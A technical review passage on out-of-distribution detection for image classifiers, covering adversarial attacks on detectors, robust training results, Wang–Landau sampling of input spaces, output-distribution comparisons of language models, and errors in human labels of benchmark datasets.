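An AUROC of 0.10 means that the attack has reversed the order of the two groups, so that OOD images usually get more confidence than normal ones. A detector with the opposite rule would have an AUROC of 0.90, so the low figure shows that the attack defeats this particular detector, but not that the TV distance between the outputs is small. But an attacker who knew about the opposite rule could stop the attack halfway, where the groups overlap.

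### Attacks on the classifier alone

Most adversarial images are designed to change the classifier's label, without regard to the detector. Chen and colleagues also tested their detectors on such images, using thresholds that flagged 5% of unaltered normal images. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and at most 8% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues think an OOD detector should accept these images, because a slightly altered image of a horse still shows a horse.

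*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* treats the same behaviour as a failure. It tested 16 detectors for already trained networks on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Only two had partial success, and both were versions of the distance measure that Lee and colleagues used on internal activations. The performance of detectors that use only outputs depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.85 against DeepFool but 0.40 against projected gradient descent.

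The two papers differ on what the detector is for. If it is meant to find unfamiliar objects, it should accept the altered horse. A bank trying to stop fraud also needs to catch the altered 3, so it would need another test alongside the OOD detector.

### What robust training recovers

*HALO* compares several defences against much larger changes, up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Like ALOE, its own method trains on altered normal images and altered unrelated images, but it has separate loss terms for performance with and without an attack. It also uses an ordinary network as a helper to keep the classifier sensitive to changes larger than the intended size. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over six OOD collections.

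| Training method | No attack | Normal images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| ALOE | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| ATD | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| *HALO* | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

ATOM trains only against altered OOD images and offers almost no protection when the attacker alters normal ones. ATD trains a separate network to recognize OOD images from the classifier's features. ALOE does far worse here than in its own tests, where the changes to the images were an eighth as large.

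Robust training also reduces performance on unaltered images. The best defence in the table has a lower AUROC on these images than plain outlier exposure. Its network classifies 84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* lists 95% for an ordinary network of the same type.

The defence did much worse with CIFAR-100 as the training set. Its AUROC was 0.77 without an attack, 0.52 when the attacker altered either group and 0.30 when the attacker altered both. No method did better than guessing in the last case.

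These figures are for an attacker who has the network's weights. In a test with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 0.86 without an attack and 0.45 when an attacker with the weights altered both sets of images. It was 0.69 both when the attacker prepared the images on a different model and when the attacker could only query the network. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps but does not restore the original performance.

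*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) presents SaGD, a method meant to accept altered normal images and still reject OOD ones. SaGD trains on altered images and measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Its AUROC, averaged over one test without an attack and five with different attacks, was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for ATD. Its FPR95 was 28% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.

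The gap between 0.88 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100 probably has more to do with the attacks than with the defences. The attacks in *HALO* target the detector's score, whereas Li and colleagues used standard toolbox attacks, which normally target the classifier's label. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was slightly higher under projected gradient descent (0.881) than without an attack (0.873), which would be strange if the attack had targeted the detector. Li and colleagues also tested what they call adaptive attacks, but these adjust their search settings, not their target.

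SaGD needs the network's internal representations, so an observer who sees only the outputs could not run it. ALOE and the method in *HALO* change how the provider trains the network, but an observer can then compute the detection score from the softmax probabilities alone.

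## Sampling every possible input by its output

Many different images can produce the same output, so an observer who sees only a logit can't work out which image it came from. What the observer can infer depends on what most of those images look like. If most images with a logit of −10 are handwritten zeros, that logit is good evidence of a zero. If nearly all of them are static, the observer can infer very little from the logit alone. The observer therefore needs to know what share of the inputs that give this output mean anything to a person.

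Answering this question requires counting the inputs that produce each output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate these counts in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*. Weitang Liu, the lead author, had also led the earlier work on the energy score. The team studied classifiers that tell handwritten 0s from 1s using a single logit, which is positive for "1" and negative for "0".

### A count of inputs for every output

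Let Ω be the set of all possible inputs and f(x) the logit for input x. The *output distribution over the input space* is a count:

ρ(z) = the number of inputs x in Ω with f(x) = z

Logits can take almost any value, so Liu and colleagues group them into bins one unit wide and count the inputs in each bin.

Suppose an image has four pixels, each black or white, and a model outputs the number of white pixels. Of the 16 possible images, one gives 0, four give 1, six give 2, four give 3 and one gives 4. If a person recognizes two of the six images with output 2 as diagonal strokes, the meaningful share at that output is one third. The output distribution gives only the total of six, so people have to look at the images to count the meaningful ones.

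The same counting problem occurs in physics. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, every point on a grid has a spin that points up or down, and the energy is low when neighbouring spins point the same way. Only two arrangements have the lowest energy, all up and all down, while enormous numbers have an energy near the middle of the range. Physicists call the number of arrangements at each energy the *density of states*.

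| Physics | Classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Arrangement of spins | Image |
| Energy of the arrangement | Logit for the image |
| Density of states | Output distribution over the input space |
| Entropy, the logarithm of the density | S(z) = ln ρ(z) |

Nobody can list all 2⁶²⁷² possible MNIST images. Drawing images at random doesn't help much, because nearly all of them are static and give similar logits. Random draws would almost never produce a real digit or any other image with an uncommon output. Physicists had the same problem sampling states with rare energies, and Liu and colleagues adapted one of their solutions.

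### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau (2001), in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, estimate the density of states with a random walk that spends about the same amount of time at every energy, however rare. The walk uses two histograms. One holds the current estimate g of the number of arrangements at each energy, and the other, H, records how often the walk has recently visited each energy. For a classifier, it works as follows:

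1. Set g to 1 and H to 0 for every output bin, and start from any image.
2. Propose a small random change, such as a new value for one pixel, and query the model for the new output.
3. Accept the change with probability min(g(old output)/g(new output), 1). Otherwise, keep the old image.
4. Multiply g for the current output by a factor f, which starts at e, or about 2.718. Add one to H for that output.
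5. When H is roughly flat, replace f with its square root and reset H to 0, but keep g.
6. Repeat until f is almost exactly 1.

The rule in step 3 favours outputs that the walk has rarely visited. If the walk has spent its first three steps at one output, g there is e³, or about 20. The walk always accepts a move to an output where g is still 1. That move raises g at the new output to e, so the walk accepts an immediate move back with probability e/e³, or about 14%. This pushes the walk towards rare outputs that ordinary random sampling would miss.

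The four-pixel images show why the visits even out once g is correct. Output 0 has one image and output 1 has four. From output 1, only one of the four possible pixel changes leads to output 0, and the walk always accepts it because 4/1 is more than 1. From output 0, all four changes lead to output 1, but the walk accepts a proposed change only with probability 1/4. The chance of switching outputs at each step is therefore 1/4 in both directions, so the walk spends equal time at both outputs.

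A flat H therefore suggests that g is approximately right. Wang and Landau call H flat when every energy has at least 80% of the average number of visits. At that point, the error in g is roughly proportional to ln f. A large f produces a rough estimate quickly, but it keeps changing g by a large factor at each visit, so f has to shrink. Taking the square root of f halves ln f, so ln f starts at 1 and drops below 10⁻⁸, their suggested stopping point, after 27 rounds.

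The result gives only relative counts, such as four times as many images at one output as at another. To get absolute counts, the user needs one known count. For the magnet, this is the number of arrangements with the lowest energy, which is two. For a classifier, it could be the total number of possible images.

Wang and Landau tested the method on a 32 by 32 grid of spins, for which exact counts were available, and found an average error of 0.035% in the logarithm of the density. They noted that the walk doesn't exactly satisfy the usual balance condition for such methods, because g changes at every step, but it comes closer as f approaches 1. Later researchers found that the error can stop shrinking if f falls too quickly. In *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* (2007), Belardinelli therefore shrinks the update in proportion to 1/t late in the run, where t is the running time.

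### Using the gradient to choose changes

The original algorithm needs only a classifier's outputs, so an observer limited to those could run it. In practice, it makes very little progress on images, because changing a random pixel in an image of static gives another image of static with almost the same logit. The acceptance rule favours rare outputs, but random pixel changes rarely produce an image with one.

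Liu and colleagues kept the histograms and changed how the walk proposes moves. They used Gibbs-with-Gradients, which uses the model's gradient to pick a pixel worth changing. In an image of a digit, these pixels often lie along the edge of a stroke, while a random choice would usually land on the black background.

Their version also needs to know which outputs are rare. It draws a smooth line through the current estimates of S and computes how a change to each pixel xᵢ would affect −S:

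∂(−S)/∂xᵢ = −S′(z) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The first factor gives the direction in which outputs become rarer, and the second gives the pixel's effect on the logit. If images become rarer as the logit rises, the walk tends to propose changes that raise it. The fast gradient sign method uses similar information to cause errors by changing every pixel at once, whereas this walk changes one pixel at a time to reach rare outputs.

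Favouring some proposals would bias the counts, so the acceptance rule includes a correction:

A = min(1, exp(S(old) − S(new)) · q(old | new)/q(new | old))

Here q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new image from the old one, and q(old | new) is the probability of proposing the old image from the new one. If the gradient makes a move twice as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the correction halves the ratio used to decide whether to accept the move.

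The gradient version needs the model's weights, which an observer with output-only access doesn't have. Estimating the gradient pixel by pixel, as for ODIN, would add 784 queries to each step on an MNIST image. The published procedure also starts each round from a test image, which the observer may not have.

### A check against every possible image

The only way to be sure of the counts is to compare them with a full list. Liu and colleagues cropped MNIST 0s and 1s, shrank them to 5 by 5 pixels and made every pixel black or white. This leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible images, few enough to run through a classifier one by one. Their small convolutional network classified 99.7% of the test images correctly.

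Once rescaled to the same maximum, the sampler's histogram matched the full count almost exactly. This is good evidence that the method works on a small input space, but weaker evidence that it works on full-size images, where a walk can get stuck in far more places.

The histogram had one broad peak around a logit of −5 that covered almost the whole range of outputs. Liu and colleagues had expected a large peak at a logit of 0, where the classifier is undecided, with smaller peaks on each side for the two digits. The classifier assigned most of the possible images to "0", and the real test digits were a tiny part of the count.

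The sampled images also suggested how the network decides, though Liu and colleagues present this as a conjecture. Images with positive logits tended to have white pixels in the centre, where a 1 has its stroke, and those with very negative logits had black pixels there, like the hole in a 0.

### Zeros and ones at full size

They next trained a similar network on ordinary 28 by 28 MNIST images of 0s and 1s, with 256 brightness values per pixel. Its test accuracy was 97.8%, and the logits for real digits ranged from about −20 to 12.

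Most possible images had logits around −55, and the count fell steadily as the logit rose to 18, the highest value the walk found. A logit of −55 gives "1" a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. The classifier therefore labels a typical image of static as a 0 with higher confidence than it has for any real digit, so a detector that flags low confidence would accept the static.

An observer could also flag logits below −20, as long as the service reports logits or gives very precise probabilities. This wouldn't solve the problem, because unrecognizable images also dominated the range of logits that real digits produce. For each stretch of five logit units, Liu and colleagues collected 200 images, allowing 50,000 pixel changes between consecutive images so that they wouldn't be near copies. They inspected hundreds of images with logits typical of real digits and found no recognizable digits. The test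 set is full of recognizable digits with such logits, but they are too rare among all possible inputs to appear in a sample of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues had already shown that a digit classifier can label static as a digit with near-certain confidence. The sampler adds an estimate of how common such images are among the inputs that produce each output.

But the estimate's scale can't be right. Liu and colleagues report that images with a logit of 18 are rarer than those with logits around −55 by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰. There are only 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, and at least one has a logit of 18, so the true factor can't exceed e⁴³⁴⁷.

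One likely reason is that the histogram comes from only the fifth round, when the update had halved a few times. *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* (2001), a longer account of the original algorithm, recommends continuing until the update factor is very close to 1. The general pattern is still believable, because the original Wang–Landau walk also stayed near −55, and the walk with gradients reached noise at every logit even though each round began with a real digit. But the figures aren't reliable enough to calculate what share of images at a given logit are digits.

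As the logit increased, more of the sampled images had black backgrounds. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network relies heavily on background darkness to recognize a 1, and that random noise gets a negative logit because it looks more like a 0. They measured an average distance of 0.312 from noise to real 0s and 0.324 from noise to real 1s. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the distances differ by about 4% and pixel distance may not reflect which images the network treats as similar.

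The speed comparison was much clearer. With gradients, the walk covered the full range of logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds, while 60 million steps without gradients took about ten days and covered only −55 to −53. Without gradients, an observer who has to pay for every query would therefore need 60 million queries to explore two units of a 73-unit range, and would reach none of the logits that real digits produce.

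### Limits of the sampler

Wang–Landau sampling and Gibbs-with-Gradients are each guaranteed in theory to converge, but Liu and colleagues did not prove that the combination is. A flat histogram isn't proof of convergence either, because the walk could visit every output equally often and still miss whole groups of images at some outputs, for example if the only route to those images passes through outputs it rarely reaches.

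They also tried ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. The first run found logits from about −220 to −33, where the count dropped sharply. They then sampled from −30 to 20 separately, because the real digits' logits were in that range. The images looked much like those from the smaller network, though with wider noisy borders. But the sampler had not converged, and they drew no conclusions about relative counts. Wang and Landau join separate ranges by matching them at their boundaries, but these two runs leave a gap between −33 and −30.

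Another restriction is that the method was built for one output at a time. A ten-digit classifier has ten logits, and dividing each into the 400 bins used here would give 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, combinations. Physicists have extended Wang–Landau sampling to several dimensions, but the number of bins still grows exponentially with the number of outputs. An observer could instead sample one summary, such as maximum softmax probability, but this would group together images whose full outputs differ.

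Each histogram also describes only one trained network. Liu and colleagues stress that changing the network's design, training data or starting weights could change the result, so their finding that noise gets strongly negative logits is not a general rule about digit classifiers.

### Should every image count equally?

A bank receives scanned cheques, not images drawn at random from all possible combinations of pixels. Suppose it receives 10,000 handwritten 0s and 1s and one square of static, all with logits between −20 and 12. Then 99.99% of the images it receives with those logits are digits, even though digits make up practically none of the images in the uniform count. The two figures describe different sources of images, and the bank needs the first to decide what to do with the next cheque.

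In a follow-up, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) use the output distribution to evaluate models, with people scoring the sampled inputs. They argue that users of an online model can submit almost anything, so without prior knowledge of what will arrive, every possible input should count equally. Physicists call this the principle of equal a priori probabilities. A test set, by contrast, reflects the choices of the people who collected it and may leave out the inputs that cause trouble.

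The argument shows why test sets are not enough, but it doesn't justify using a uniform count as a forecast. Not knowing which images will arrive is different from knowing that all are equally likely. Even a bank that knows little about its customers can be sure that it will receive more handwriting than static. In physics, experiments also support the principle by matching its predictions, but no similar evidence supports it for images sent to a classifier.

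Attackers don't choose images uniformly either. An altered 3 is close to a real one. If every pixel of the original is fully black or white and may change by at most 0.25, each pixel can take only about a quarter of its possible values. All the altered versions of that 3 therefore make up about one in 10⁴⁷² of the possible images. Letters are similarly rare. A uniform sample thus consists almost entirely of meaningless inputs and can't show how to tell an altered 3 from a letter B.

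The uniform count is more useful for testing what the output alone guarantees. If nearly all images with a typical digit's logit are noise, the logit doesn't show that an image is a digit. The bank's confidence has to come from knowing that its images are scans of cheques, and that confidence should fall if someone finds a way to submit other images.

In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues report that the same sampler found recognizable 1s when they applied it to a generative model, which learns what typical images look like. They use this result to answer another possible objection, that the sampler can't find digits, and conclude that the digits were missing because of the classifier, whose training doesn't force it to reserve high or low logits for real digits. They speculate that a classifier that did reserve them over the whole input space could also be used to generate digits, since a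 sampler could look for extreme logits.

### Later samplers and language models

In the same follow-up, Liu and colleagues applied the method to photographs and text. They trained a ResNet to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 images with 93% accuracy. The images sampled at extreme logits had some visible shapes but were mostly uninformative. They also sampled inputs to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, which had 91% test accuracy. The samples with strongly positive logits were strings of unrelated words that included "dazzling" or "refreshing", so evidently a few favourable words were enough for a confident answer, even without grammar.

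The follow-up also describes two changes to the sampler. The discrete Langevin proposal can change many pixels at once instead of one, and parallel tempering with histogram reweighting replaces Wang–Landau. For text, the parallel tempering method samples by *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. It runs several walks at different temperatures T, each visiting a text in proportion to exp(−NLL/T). Walks at high temperatures move freely, those at low temperatures concentrate on likely texts, and the walks can swap places so that none stays stuck.

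These walks visit likely texts too often, but by a known amount, so the counts can be corrected:

ρ(z) ∝ H(z) · exp(z/T)

H(z) is the number of visits to texts with an NLL of z. If a walk with T = 0.1 visits NLLs of 2 and 3 equally often, there must be about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as many texts with an NLL of 3 as with an NLL of 2. Unlike Wang–Landau, the method doesn't have to learn the weights while it runs.

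Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, use this sampler to compare two language models:

1. Choose a range of NLLs in which the texts make some sense to people.
2. Sample texts to which the first model gives an NLL in that range, in proportion to how many such texts there are at each value.
3. Compute the second model's NLL for the same texts and record the differences.
4. Repeat with the models swapped, and use the texts that both models place in the range to put the two counts on the same scale.

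Liu and colleagues tested this on sequences of eight digits, of which there are only 10⁸. Two small models had learned to produce sequences whose digits sum to a multiple of 30. The researchers counted four groups: sequences sampled from the smaller model to which the larger model assigned (1) lower or (2) higher probability, and sequences sampled from the larger model to which the smaller model assigned (3) higher or (4) lower probability. The estimated group sizes were in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, close to the true 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73.

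The table gives results for real language models, calculated from the published ratios. Text lengths are in tokens.

| First and second model | Text length | First model's texts that the second finds less likely | Second model's texts that the first finds less likely | Second model's texts in range, relative to the first's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 25 | 98% | 99% | 1.0 |
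| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 100 | About 100% | About 100% | 30 |
| Llama, Llama 2 (7B versions) | 25 | 99% | 99% | 1.6 |

Each model almost always gave the other's texts a lower probability than the other model did. GPT-2 medium gave some of GPT-2 small's texts an NLL 3.95 higher, which makes a typical token about 50 times less likely. A second model can therefore help detect texts to which only one model assigns a high probability. Similarly, other networks usually fail to recognize a network's late-stage metamers. However, the percentages include even tiny differences, so they overstate how often a practical detector would flag a text.

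The pattern changed when the second model was a copy of GPT-2 small with a little random noise added to its weights. The original then assigned almost all of the copy's texts a higher probability than the copy did. Liu and colleagues suggest using this as a first sign that someone has disguised a copied model, and then running other checks.

*Model-diff* also abandons part of the argument for equal weighting. Liu and colleagues exclude most possible token sequences because they are random and not useful to analyse, and count texts equally only within a chosen range of NLLs. This removes most but not all of the nonsense. Texts with very low NLLs often repeat the same few words, such as "grocery stores", and people have to decide where the sensible range starts and ends. The range also depends on the model and the length of the text. It was 2 to 4 for GPT-2 with 25 tokens, 4 to 5 for GPT-2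 with 100, and 3.5 to 4.5 for the Llama models.

*OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most recent work in this line, covers versions of GPT-2 and OLMo as well as DistilBERT and image classifiers, all models whose weights researchers can download. To sample a closed language model in the same way, an observer would need its probability for every token of any text they submit, and the efficient samplers also use gradients. A service that returns the 5 or 20 most likely next tokens provides neither these probabilities nor gradients.

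## What human labels add

The output distribution gives the number of inputs that produce each output, but people have to label a sample of those inputs to estimate what share is meaningful. Labels can also separate inputs that no output-only detector could, such as a letter and a digit that produce identical logits.

### Two questions for the annotator

An annotator can sort most inputs by asking whether the input belongs to any of the model's classes and, if so, whether the model predicted that class. The table applies these two questions to images that the digit classifier labelled 8.

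| Belongs to a class? | Matches the prediction? | Conclusion | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The prediction is correct | A clean 8; an altered 8 that failed to mislead the model |
| Yes | No | The model made an error | A badly written 3; the altered 3 |
| No | Does not apply | No digit would be correct | The letter B; static |
| Unclear | Unclear | People may disagree | A scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8 |

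In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) combine the two questions in an imaginary perfect labeller, which assigns every input either its true class or a "garbage class". In practice, they use a group of people instead. Also asking whether the input shows anything recognizable would split the garbage class, separating the letter from the static.

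Labels can't show why the model made an error. A badly written 3 and an altered 3 get the same labels, and an annotator could tell them apart only with the original image or a record of where each came from. Even an unaltered image can be part of an attack. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs meant to show objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because a network had confidently assigned them to a known class. A classifier could receive one of these photographs by chance or because an attacker searched for it, and the pixels would be the same in both cases.

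Human labelers need to check an image's class as well as whether it is recognizable, and the class check is easy to forget. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five tools that produce images meant to make a classifier fail. The tools start from an image with a known label, in this study a 5 or a pizza, and count a failure when the classifier gives a different label. Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people what the resulting images showed, and two people judged each image.

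On MNIST, people recognized 96% of the images as digits, but two of the tools often turned the 5 into another digit. Only 58% and 54% of their recognizable images were still 5s. Fewer images kept their label on photographs of house numbers, with an average of 38% of the recognizable ones. People recognized 90% of one tool's images, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. If an altered 5 now looks like a 1 and the classifier answers 1, the tool records a correct prediction as a failure.

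### Precision over the whole input space

In their 2023 follow-up, Liu and colleagues combine human labels with the output distribution in a method called OmniInput. After the sampler collects inputs from every bin of output values, annotators score each one from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the predicted class. The average score in a bin is its *precision per bin*, r(z). A bin with an average of 0.5 may contain only half-convincing images, or equal numbers of perfect digits and static images, so the average alone doesn't show how many inputs are meaningless.

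The next step is to combine the bins. Suppose a user accepts an image as a "1" whenever its logit is at least λ. With ρ(z) for the number of inputs in each bin, the formulas are:

precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over all z ≥ λ

recall(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / N, summed over all z ≥ λ

Precision is the share of accepted images that people consider good. Recall is the share of the input space's N good images that the user accepts. Lowering λ step by step and plotting precision against recall gives a precision-recall curve. For language models, where a low NLL means high confidence, the sums run over z ≤ λ instead.

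Here is an invented example with three bins, which together contain every good image.

| Logit | Images, ρ | Precision per bin, r | Good images, rρ | Precision if λ is here | Recall if λ is here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 21% | 17% |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.2% | 100% |

At λ = 10, the user accepts 10,100 images, of which 2,090 are good, so precision is 21%. The unweighted average of the three scores would be 0.37, which doesn't describe any of the thresholds well. The largest accepted bin almost entirely determines precision because it contains almost all the accepted images.

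Recall is much more sensitive to the precision in the last bin. If that precision were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the total number of good images would be 22,090, and recall at λ = 10 would drop from 17% to 9%. Labelling 50 images from that bin would not settle which value is right, because the chance of finding no good ones is about 61% if the precision is 0.01 and 36% if it is 0.02. Finding no good images among the 50 would be compatible with a precision of up to about 0.06, which would mean 60,000 good images in the last bin, far more than in the other two combined.

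Liu and colleagues don't know N for real models either, so they calculate recall only up to an unknown constant. This is enough to draw the shape of one model's curve. To compare two models, they put both on a common scale the same way *Model-diff* does.

### What the labels showed

Liu and colleagues first checked the method on a small model of the eight-digit sequences that sum to a multiple of 30, so that arithmetic could replace human judgement. In each bin, the precision estimated from samples closely matched the precision calculated from all 10⁸ sequences.

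Other models need people to label their sampled images. The network that tells aeroplanes from cars had a test accuracy of 93.34%, but its precision over the input space was close to zero because its sampled images were generally unrecognizable. The sampler hadn't converged for this network, which would normally make the weights ρ(z) unreliable. This has little effect on the precision, because a weighted average of values near zero is near zero whatever the weights. A network for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 88% test accuracy, had a precision of 0. It assigned many uninformative images the same near-certain probabilities as real photographs.

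For language models, the annotators scored only texts in a middle range of NLLs, which excluded most of the repetitive and random ones. In that range, both GPT-2 models mostly produced understandable text at 25 tokens. At 100 tokens, both had low precision, though the medium model did better than the small one. Of two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, the older had higher precision at 25 tokens. Liu and colleagues present these results as demonstrations of the method, and 30 labels per bin from one narrow range would not support a general ranking of the models.

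For one of the image models, the precision-recall curve settled after 40 to 50 labels per bin, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't change it much. But rare good images, such as real digits, could still be missing.

People also disagree about the scores. When three annotators labelled the same images, their precision values differed, and by more for some models than for others. Everyone gives static a 0, but one person might give a blurry loop 0.3 and another 0.7. In a smaller check on text, two people scored the same samples in six bins. The average precision ranged from 0.19 to 0.26, with a spread of 0.01 to 0.05 within a bin. That spread is as large as most of the differences between the bins, so the data can't show which bins contain the better text.

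Nearly all the labels from such samples fall in the "no class" row of the table. Altered digits are too rare among all possible images to appear in them. To study altered digits, people have to label images close to real ones.

### Small changes need labels too

Researchers usually limit the size of an adversarial change to guarantee that the image keeps its original label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this guarantee. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program found the closest training image from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the digit towards that image, altering no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also made 50 images by hand in an image editor under the same kind of limit.

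Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. All of them agreed on 98 out of 100 ordinary digits. An altered digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the annotators agreed on a new one.

| Largest change to a pixel | Made by | Images with a new label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the images with the 0.4 limit to a *certified* network. Its designers had proved that for 87% of test digits, no change within that limit could stop the network from predicting the original label. Consistent with this proof, the network gave the original label to 96% of the program's images. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade images.

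A network can be this stable and still be wrong. For example, if ink is 1 and paper is 0, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 leaves ink at 0.6 or more and paper at 0.4 or less. A classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white would undo the whole change and still output the old digit, while people see the new one in shades of grey. Feature squeezing wouldn't flag such an image, because it checks for changes in the prediction.

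In these images, the true class changes but the prediction doesn't, which is the reverse of the mistake on the altered 3. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against one kind of mistake made the other more common. On images that people had relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. The number of images is small, but the other defended networks also did worse than the undefended one.

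The hazard also affects images other than digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, of which a leading robust classifier got 2,629 wrong. After showing these to people and to GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had either drawn in an object from another class or made the original object impossible to see. More than a quarter of the apparent errors were therefore not clear errors, and counting them as successful attacks would overstate the number of adversarial inputs.

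Some attacks have no limit on how much they change an image and may, for example, alter an object's colour or texture. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge such images, starts from the premise that without a limit there is no mathematical guarantee that a change is imperceptible. Tramèr and colleagues' results show that human labels are needed even with a limit, unless it is small enough for the task, which can only be determined by asking people.

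### Wrong labels in OOD test sets

OOD test sets have a similar weakness. Their makers usually assume that every image from a collection with different category names shows something outside the model's classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each collection that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers, ignoring unclear images.

| OOD collection | Share of images showing an ImageNet class |
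| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the categories overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture includes an object from an ImageNet class. Images in the "striped" category of Textures, for example, often show zebras. A network that confidently answers "zebra" is right, but the test counts the image as an OOD input that the detector missed.

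Familiar images mislabelled as OOD limit how well any detector can score. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will also accept about 95% of those hidden in the OOD set. In Species, these accepted images make up 54% of the set, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 54%. Better networks can also score worse because they recognize more. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a strong network recognized a pole at the roadside and a weaker one recognized nothing, so the weaker network scored better on that image. Removing the mislabelled images more than halved FPR95 in some cases. On all four collections that Bitterwolf and colleagues retested this way, the removal helped a detector based on distances between internal activations more than it helped MSP, so the errors had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

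In-distribution data has errors as well. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. The annotators first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how far each of them zoomed in, so they switched to labelling objects that stand out at first sight.

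Images labelled as having no valid class could make a good OOD test, but only after another check. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) rechecked 2,597 images that the relabelling team had marked "no ImageNet-1k class" or "uncertain". Two annotators judged each image using reverse image search, a GPT-5.4 description and examples of similar classes, and a third joined when they disagreed.

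| Earlier mark | Images | Outside the 1,000 classes | Inside them after all | Still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ImageNet-1k class | 474 | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 21% | 36% | 43% |

When trained people said an image fitted no class, they were wrong about as often as they were demonstrably right. An annotator can keep ten digits in mind, but saying "none of these" with 1,000 classes means ruling out every one, including some that only a specialist can tell apart. One of the confirmed OOD images shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

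The 655 confirmed images were very hard for detectors. No combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried had an FPR95 below 51%. This figure doesn't represent OOD images in general, because each of these photographs had already fooled the people who checked the original collection. The test leaves out the unclear images, which may be harder still. Riccio and Tonella likewise discarded images when their two annotators disagreed about whether they were recognizable (24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the tool), so results on the remaining images cover the easier part of the problem.

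### Substitutes for human annotators

Labelling is slow, so researchers have tried several automatic replacements, including the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), a common score for image generators. FID compares the average and spread of the features a network computes for two collections of images, and a lower score means that the collections are more alike. Liu and colleagues compared FID with their annotators' scores. Samples from two of their digit models had similar FIDs, but people gave one model's samples about 0.9 and the other's 0. For a third model, people gave images at a logit of 17 a score of 0.73 and images at −22 a score of 0.22, but FID was slightly better for the images at −22 (405) than for those at 17 (434).

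Another replacement is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A large rebuilding error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella tested two such detectors against their human labels and found 78% agreement on average, but the detectors failed completely in some cases. One tool had produced MNIST digits with grey patches in the background. People recognized 75 of these images and rejected 18. One detector rejected 65 of the 75 that people recognized and accepted all 18 that they rejected. On ImageNet, the detectors accepted everything, including patchworks of realistic texture that people said showed no real object. An autoencoder measures how similar an image is to the training data, not whether people can recognize what it shows.

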